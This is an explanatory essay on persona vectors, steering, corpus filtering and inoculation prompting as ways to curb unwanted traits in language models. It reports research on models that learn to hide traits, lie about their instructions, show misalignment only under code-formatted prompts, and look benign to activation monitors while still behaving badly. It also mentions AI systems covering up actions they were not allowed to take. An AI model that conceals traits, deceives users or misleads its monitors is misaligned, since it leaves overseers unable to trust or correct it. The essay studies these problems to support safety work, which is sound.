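An older worry is that a model trained not to show a trait may learn to hide it rather than lose it. Anthropic warns that a model trained to suppress emotional expression may keep the underlying representations and learn to mask them, and that this "learned deception" could spread to other situations.

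Marks and colleagues expect the same from small untruths. If a company keeps its assistant's instructions private by training it to say that it doesn't know them, the assistant practises lying, and the persona account predicts that it will become more willing to lie elsewhere. It would be better to train it to say that it can't share them. Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about training models to deny that they have moral status. The model might portray an assistant that believes it deserves moral consideration and resents having to deny it.

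There is fairly good evidence that representations survive. The direction borrowed from a related model worked in a model that had seemed to lack the trait. In Anthropic's emotion study, steering with "desperate" sometimes increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed calm. Both results show that a trait can be present inside a model without appearing in its words. But training against the trait had not taught either model to conceal anything.

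To see what bad conduct remained after training against it, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Misaligned answers almost vanished on the usual questions, but appeared 0.4 per cent of the time when a prompt asked for answers formatted as code. Mixing the good and bad examples together would have hidden much more misalignment from a developer who tested only the usual questions. With 90 per cent insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on those questions and 25 per cent of the time with the code format.

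This misconduct is hidden, but not necessarily deceitful. Someone who swears only among friends isn't lying to their family. To conceal a trait, a model would have to keep it and avoid showing it because someone might object. Such concealment would require unspoken beliefs about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such beliefs in Claude Opus 4.6, but did not trace them to the suppression of any trait.

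A more direct experiment would train two copies of an irritable model. Researchers would train one to write politely regardless of its internal activity, and the other on examples of handling situations in ways that keep the "anger" vector's activation low. They would then ask both copies questions on unrelated topics where lying would give them an advantage. If Anthropic is right, the first copy should lie more.

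Preventative steering and inoculation may carry less of this risk, since neither rewards a model for hiding what it represents. Developers could still create the problem if they trained a model until its persona vectors looked harmless. After Grant and colleagues trained a steered model on very evil data, its activity along the evil vector was further from evil than the original model's, yet its answers still scored 33 for evil. Developers who monitored only that direction might have thought the model had improved.

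### Steering compared with filtering

| Method | What developers need to know first | Costs found so far | How the trait can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the corpus | Which documents teach the trait | Harmless text lost, and weaker detection of disguised abuse | Through missed text, later training or the prompt |
| Steering a finished model | A direction for the trait | Usually under 5 points on knowledge tests, once 12.3, and easier jailbreaks | As soon as someone stops steering |
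| Preventative steering | A direction, and which training data to use it on | About half of a harmless habit lost | Through other routes during training, and probably through later training |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the bad behaviour in words | About half of a harmless habit lost with three prompts | When a prompt resembles the one used in training |

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so undoing it means training a new model. Steering a finished model is reversible, both by the developer and by anyone who downloads an open-weight model and wants the trait back. O'Brien and colleagues used filtering to give open-weight models lasting protection against biology questions. No method in the table has given comparable protection against a propensity.

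Lies are easier to label for steering than for filtering. Filtering requires recognising other people's lies from the text alone, which is hard. To find a direction for lying, a researcher can tell a model to lie in some answers and be honest in others, so the researcher knows which answers are lies. The resulting direction might still miss a model that, like the one that switches from Alice to Bob, deceives its users without playing a liar.

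Filtering may also make steering harder, so a developer who removed nearly all deceit from the corpus might find the deceit that remained harder to control. Steering depends on the model representing the trait, and Li and colleagues found toxicity easier to steer away in a model trained on 4chan posts. Inoculation depends on the model understanding the request. After Tan and colleagues taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it had not done before. A similar fact about Alice and capital letters worked less well. By the same reasoning, a request for manipulation could not inoculate a model that had never learned what manipulation is.

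Nearly all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning, where the bad examples are recent and the researchers chose them. Preventative steering throughout all of pretraining would be different, because a liar's emails make up a tiny part of the corpus and someone would have to decide when to add the vector.

### Monitoring in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a shift towards research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity, so the team evidently did not consider them finished.

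Such tools are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what happens inside them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which AI systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. People investigating such a case want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, but persona vectors can reveal only the traits that someone thought to measure.
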